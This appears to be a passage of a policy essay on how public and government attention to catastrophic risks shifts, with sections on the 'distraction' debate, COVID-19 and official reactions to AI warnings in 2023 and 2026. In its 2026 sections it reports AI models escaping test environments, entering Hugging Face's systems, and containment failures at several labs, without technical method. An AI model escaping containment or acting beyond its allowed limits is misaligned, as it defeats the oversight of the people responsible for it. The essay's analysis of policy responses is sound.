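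Germany has a strong civil service and well-developed parliamentary committees, which let it handle many subjects at once. Knill and Steinebach expect other democracies to show at least as much displacement, but they did not test this.

How much subjects compete for attention also depends on the rules. In the Italian parliament, each party may ask one question a week at question time, whatever its size, while individual members may submit unlimited written questions. In *Under pressure*, Cavalieri, Kushi and Russo (2025) call question time a "zero-sum game". A party that uses its weekly question to ask about a pandemic can't also ask about AI, but its members can still do so in written questions, which few people will notice. Researchers whose subject is out of fashion may do better with written questions, consultations and technical committees than with the most visible parts of politics.

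Sisco and colleagues drew a more hopeful lesson from their results, arguing that appeals about climate change could succeed as well during a new crisis as before it, or even better, and that such a crisis might be a good time to introduce climate policies. That is plausible for people who are already listening, but it is harder to reconcile with the fall in attention they measured, because people who pay less attention are less likely to notice an appeal at all.

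### Extinction and the present harms of AI

People who work on different dangers from AI have a similar dispute. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) recounts that the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Such critics worry about harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs. Some also suspect that talk of a speculative future suits technology companies. A House of Lords committee agreed that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not dismiss catastrophic risks entirely, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

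Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about what AI might do.

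The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. These are the differences from the control group:

| Rating of AI's present harms | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them, out of 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
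| How likely they are, out of 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much they would matter, out of 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the large number of hypotheses they tested. The fall of 0.42 comes very close to significance and is the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis. It did not recur in June, when there were more participants and each rated several statements about present harms instead of one. Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

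The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about biased software. They can't show what years of such headlines would do. Participants also gave their ratings without having to choose between dangers, and forcing a choice made a large difference in the surveys by Coleman and colleagues.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* (2025) treats the result as refuting the distraction claim. Gilardi was more careful, saying that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

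Critics can reply that public opinion was never their main concern. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The paper on the Global Digital Compact adds that fears of extinction among people in rich countries can attract investment while people in poorer countries suffer from AI already in use.

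The German evidence gives this reply some support, since parliaments have limited time. But the time they spend on AI is not fixed. Suppose a committee holds 20 sessions a year on AI, 18 on present harms and two on extinction. If extinction takes up eight of the 20, present harms lose six sessions. If alarm about extinction instead leads the committee to hold 40 sessions on AI, 15 of them on extinction, present harms gain seven. The extra 20 sessions then displace other subjects, which may have nothing to do with AI.

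To find out which of these has happened, researchers would have to count hearings, research grants and regulators' staff for each kind of harm, before and after extinction became a prominent topic in 2023. They would also have to allow for AI's rapid improvement, which would have drawn attention to every kind of harm anyway. In Britain, some interest has spread from present harms to extinction. Sexualised deepfakes made parliamentarians curious about AI, which helped ControlAI's briefings on extinction.

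### COVID-19 and interest in catastrophic risk

CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, said in 2020 that COVID-19 showed a lack of preparation for catastrophes in general, including nuclear war and climate change, though it did not itself threaten extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The centre decided to treat the pandemic as a case study. Its staff also helped with the emergency response. Several worked on a list of 275 ways to slow the spread of the virus, and one advised the Liberal Democrats on leaving lockdown.

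Researchers' time is limited too. Jehn and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning global catastrophic or existential risk dipped in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Output on pandemics rose, while output on every other topic in the field fell or stayed the same. They suggest that researchers studying other catastrophes switched to the virus. In the short run, COVID-19 seems to have displaced work on other dangers even among the people most committed to them.

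The Cambridge centre later tried to work out which lessons from the pandemic would apply to other risks. Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, think that knowledge about masks and social distancing is of little use against dangerous AI, but that lessons about governance, communication and preparation might carry over. They planned to look for "inflection points", moments when a different decision could have changed the course of the pandemic. For each, they would ask what officials knew, how they decided, what they were able to do and what they told the public.

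The examples Rietveld and colleagues give suggest that governments do not easily apply lessons from one danger to another. Expert panels had reviewed the responses to SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, MERS and Ebola, and told governments how to prepare. Britain had held exercises on coronaviruses, yet the government based its early response to COVID-19 on plans for influenza. If officials did not apply what they had learned about one coronavirus to the next, they are unlikely to apply it to AI unless somebody works out how it is relevant. Rietveld and colleagues also point out that governments were better prepared for pandemics than for most other global catastrophes, at least in principle, because health agencies and laboratories already existed. A country that responded badly to COVID-19 in 2020 would probably do worse in a disaster for which it has no agency.

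The United Nations did take up the wider subject in *Our Common Agenda*, published in September 2021, in which the secretary-general proposed a regular report on global risks, an "Emergency Platform" for complex global crises and a special envoy for future generations. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, finm and ab (2021) told readers in effective altruism that the report discussed existential risk explicitly and showed "unexpectedly strong interest from the UN". At least one proposal was carried out, since the United Nations has published a *Global Risk Report* that it says grew out of the 2021 plan. Reports are among the easiest things for an international body to produce, so this is modest evidence of commitment.

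In 2025, Sundaram and Mani wrote that national and international forums were paying more attention to catastrophic risks, "spurred on by the COVID-19 pandemic and the Russia-Ukraine war". They also credited a growing recognition that risks are connected. Their view deserves some weight because they follow the field closely, but they did not try to measure how much each cause contributed.

The publication figures can't settle the question either, because interest was growing long before the pandemic. Sundaram and Mani date the sharp rise in publications to about 2010. According to Jehn and colleagues, output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to about 150 in 2023, an average of 23 per cent a year. At a steady 23 per cent, the field would have produced about 65 documents in 2019 and reached 150 in 2023 without any effect from COVID-19. If the pandemic had an effect, growth should be faster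 after 2020 than before. Even then, some of the extra growth could be due to AI, the field's largest topic, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and the statement on extinction followed in May 2023.

Individual decisions are easier to trace. The House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks is clearly linked to the pandemic, because campaigners asked for it in response. The link is less certain for the American law of 2022, because it followed both COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine.

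A better test would use dangers that no recent event had made more prominent. If COVID-19 led governments to take rare disasters seriously in general, they should have become more interested in very large volcanic eruptions, which have little to do with viruses, Ukraine or AI. The American law mentions supervolcanoes, but Britain's public risk register and New Zealand's draft briefing on long-term hazards still left out very large eruptions abroad several years after the pandemic began.

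## How governments responded to AI warnings and incidents

Governments have paid serious attention to the dangers of AI twice, in 2023 and in 2026. Warnings alone prompted the first period of attention. The second also involved accidents, although these did little visible harm.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause work on large language models for six months. The statement on extinction followed in May. In November the British government brought ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first global summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

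The declaration was not binding, but around the same time Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for dangerous abilities. Like the search for asteroids, this remedy was cheap and specific and had few opponents, and governments adopted it without waiting for an accident.

Politicians may have been following other people's lead on AI. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion articles about AI in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them, people in companies 15, and politicians 14. Politicians' small share is unusual for Sweden, where voters in the 1980s and 1990s tended to take their views on computers and robots from the parties. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it fits the idea that an epistemic community defines a problem before politicians take it up.

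Official interest in safety soon declined. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he would talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Days later, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a "regulatory winter" in which the Trump administration tried to curb federal and state rules and the EU proposed changes to its own AI Act.

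The fifteen months between the Bletchley and Paris summits somewhat resemble Downs's issue-attention cycle. But Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and the change of government explains the American shift at least as well as fading interest does. Downs also predicted that new offices would outlast the interest that created them, and that prediction has held up better. The renamed institute kept testing models, and in November 2026 the British prime minister relied on its advice.

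### What drove the measures of June 2026

AI safety returned to the policy agenda in spring 2026, before most people had heard of an AI model escaping from a test. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of weaknesses in the software the internet depends on. Bracy links a "regulatory spring" partly to this model, and notes that Trump then signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced AI.

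The order set up a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their best models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of a model at the government's request.

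Concern about what hackers could do with such models evidently drove the executive order. It probably drove the export-control action too, since export controls exist to keep dangerous technology away from foreign rivals. The strongest action any government took against an AI company in these months was not a response to the accidents, which were disclosed later that summer.

This is encouraging for people who want governments to act before a disaster. It also supports describing the risk in ordinary policy terms, because officials already had laws and staff for dealing with cyberattacks and exports. The same administration was much less receptive to the wider argument. Trump opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

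### The reactions since July

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced containment failures, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

The official reactions differ a good deal in force. A statement costs its author little, and an inquiry obliges somebody to answer questions. A proposal sets out a rule that does not yet exist, while a binding measure has legal effect. The table includes the two American measures of June for comparison:

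| Date in 2026 | Action | Kind | After the disclosures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary framework for companies | No |
| 12 June | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding measure | No |
| 3 August | Letter from leaders of a House subcommittee | Inquiry | Yes |
| 3 August | Letter from 15 Republican attorneys general | Inquiry | Yes |
| Summer to October | Federal Trade Commission probe | Inquiry | Start date unclear |
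| September | Senator Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Proposal | Yes |
| October onwards | European Commission's questions and planned investigations | Inquiry | Yes |
| 30 November | Prime Minister Burnham's call for a compact | Statement and proposal | Yes |

Officials sent the first letters within about a week of the incident. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, a newsletter article from early August, reports that the leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, the attorneys general of 15 states called the incident "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant data. Lawyers often send such a demand before an investigation or a lawsuit.

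The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has gone beyond sending letters and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had been investigating possible violations of consumer protection law since that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safeguards and privacy as well as on incidents, so the disclosures may be only one reason for the investigation. The subpoenas require the two companies to respond but don't create any new rules for other companies.

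In Europe, the AI Office happened to gain the power to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, just after the first disclosures. The office, which is part of the European Commission and supervises the most capable models, could now threaten fines. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news in October that the office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of that report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

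The Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. But Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. The Act also may not apply, because it exempts research and these accidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

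If the exemption holds, the incidents will have exposed a specific gap in the law, as Chernobyl did. A proposal to fill the equivalent gap in American law already exists. On 24 August, LawAI and a Washington think tank held an event on the incidents, with a member of Congress as the main speaker. At the event, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more information about how companies use their models internally. Arnold wanted these measures in place "before the next major incident", which fits the strategy of preparing for a crisis.

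Sanders's proposal is far more ambitious and is less likely to pass. Senator Chris Van Hollen, another critic of the companies, said in a statement that Congress should require safeguards and testing, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

### Burnham's compact

Andy Burnham's announcement combines several kinds of reaction. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

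1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of this is binding yet. Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which gives ministers a regular time to discuss it. The Budget provided another £500 million, but this has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing advanced models. The government's cybersecurity bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it was already before Parliament in March, so the summer's disclosures can't have prompted it.

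Burnham gave other reasons for acting. The AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies had told him that AI was advancing much faster than anyone had expected, and might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham pointed to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, which he thought AI tools had probably made possible.

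That list does not include the summer's escapes. They may still have influenced the second guardrail, since quick incident reporting is an obvious lesson from them. But the prime minister cited expert briefings and an attack on a British ministry, and those reasons are weak evidence that accidents at American companies caused the change.

### Did the incidents act as focusing events?

The disclosures fit most of Birkland's definition. They were sudden, they revealed that greater harm was possible, and officials and the public learned of them at about the same time. They fit the rest less well. The harm fell on a few organisations rather than a town or a coastline, so reporters had no evacuated families to interview, and after several similar announcements in a few weeks, such incidents no longer looked rare.

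Digital Spirits lists several earlier incidents that had done more damage but received less attention. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate most of their work. Newspapers put the story on their front pages, but Congress held one hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February, someone used AI in attacks on nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. The attacks drew very little reaction. In April, Anthropic disclosed in a 244-page document that Mythos had escaped from a test environment.

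Digital Spirits suggests that the July story drew attention because it resembled science fiction and because the company itself stressed that it mattered. If that is right, attention depends heavily on how a company words its announcement, and a company could try to avoid an inquiry by playing an incident down. The newsletter concedes that the July incident was also more serious technically. Repetition is another plausible explanation, since officials who had paid little attention to the first few stories may have been readier to react to the next.

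Most of the useful polls on public reaction were taken after both the accidents and September's warnings, so they record the effects of the two together. On 8 September, about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies in a post on X of "gambling with our lives". By X's count, the post appeared on more than 110 million people's screens. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the result as an online panic.

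To separate the two, researchers would need the same question in June, in late August and in late September. If worry had gone from 40 to 44 and then to 55 per cent, the accidents could account for at most four points of the rise, and the warnings for most of the other eleven. The few comparisons available are much cruder:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was little changed from March.
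- YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among American liberals between 2023 and 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent.
- An October 2025 YouGov survey, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), found that 53 per cent already thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

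The first of these counts against a large effect on the public, although a question about daily life may not capture fears about losing control of AI. The second shows a real increase, but it could have happened at any time in three years. Conservatives' views also did not change, which would be surprising if an accident had alarmed the whole country. The third shows that a majority was worried long before July. Common Dreams reported 63 per cent in September 2026, but the ten-point difference is poor evidence of a rise because "could end humanity" is a weaker claim than "likely to destroy humanity".

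YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) supports the view that public concern about AI changed in September. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also found growing worry in Britain, and linked its survey to that week's warnings rather than to the accidents.

The evidence that the incidents drew attention is stronger for officials than for the public. The House subcommittee, the attorneys general and the European Commission all asked about the incidents by name. Counts of front-page stories and hearings, like those of Walgrave and colleagues, would show how far the interest spread.

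### Jobs, power bills and company warnings

Americans had other reasons to dislike AI. In May, seven in ten opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48 per cent were strongly opposed (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many people blame them for higher bills. Workers were also more worried about their jobs, with 27 per cent fearing that technology would make them obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

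Such grievances make it easier for a politician to attack AI companies, whatever the politician thinks about extinction. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the same poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A lorry driver afraid of self-driving lorries and a researcher afraid of superintelligence could both give that answer.

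Each cause would lead to different policies, so comparing the policies is one way to judge which causes mattered. Anger about electricity should produce planning rules and limits on data centres, fear for jobs should produce retraining schemes or taxes, and accidents in testing should produce rules on containment and reporting. The accidents explain the inquiries well, because investigators asked about security, testing and monitoring. They explain a ban on superintelligence much less well, since the escaped models were far from superintelligent. Forecasts about future systems, including the companies' own, explain it better.

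Warnings from inside the companies are the hardest cause to separate from the accidents. Scientists had given similar estimates of the danger for years without causing a public panic. Hubinger's estimate probably sounded more believable because a model had recently escaped from a test. Bracy reports that the technology strategist Simon MacDougall told a conference before the disclosures that the biggest event does not always lead to regulation, and that timing and "how shocks combine" also matter. The warnings and accidents seem to have combined in a similar way in 2026, so there may be no clear answer to how much of the reaction each caused.

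### The case for calling it a warning shot

People who see the summer of 2026 as the long-awaited warning shot can point out that Republican attorneys general, a left-wing senator, the European Commission and a Labour prime minister all reacted, though they rarely worry about the same thing. They reacted even though nobody had died, whereas biodefence received many billions of dollars only after the anthrax letters had killed people. The events also drew attention to roughly the right danger, an AI system acting outside its limits, and the companies admitted that this had happened.

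Americans seem willing to accept fairly strong restrictions on AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

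Sceptics reply that this has produced very little. Since July, governments have asked questions, announced intentions and spent some money, mostly on cyber defence. None of the reactions dated after June in the table is a new binding rule. The companies involved have kept releasing more capable models, and the American president still opposes a slowdown. The incidents fail at least one of the strict criteria proposed by advocates of a halt, because they have not caused a backlash strong enough to stop development.

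The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities before the November midterm elections (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). When Quinnipiac asked what worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. So even voters who noticed the incidents may have drawn a different lesson from the one safety researchers hoped for.

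This dispute is partly about what "warning shot" means. The incidents qualify if the term means an event that draws attention to a larger danger, since they did that for officials and perhaps for the public. They do not yet qualify if a warning shot must lead to adequate policy, though people who want a reporting rule will judge adequacy differently from those who want a ban. The sceptics are right that politicians have found it much easier to agree on questions than on remedies. Partisanship may make agreement on remedies harder. In YouGov's September poll, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

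### Too early to measure persistence

About four months have passed since the first disclosure, too short a time to judge either the attention or the policy. Quinnipiac put concern about human survival at 73 per cent in late September. If it fades as slowly as Americans' worry about COVID-19 did, with a half-life of 25 months, it would be about 69 per cent by early December. Two polls that are each accurate to within three points can distinguish changes of a little over four points at best, so they could easily miss a decline this slow, though not a collapse to 45 per cent.

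New events would also make it harder to measure how long attention to any one event lasts. Californian officials kept thinking about earthquakes partly because several happened. If AI companies disclose an accident every few months, attention will stay high even if each story is soon forgotten, and it could drop quickly once the disclosures stop.

Passing a law takes longer than sending a letter, so the lack of new laws is not yet a failure. Congress took about 17 months to pass an oil-spill law after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and that was an unusually clear success. But the delay gives politicians time to lose interest. American bills that have not passed by early January will lapse when the new Congress meets, and Sanders would have to start again. The European Commission should have decided by then whether to open its investigations. Burnham's compact will take longer because the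 G20 countries, which include both the United States and China, have to negotiate it during 2027.
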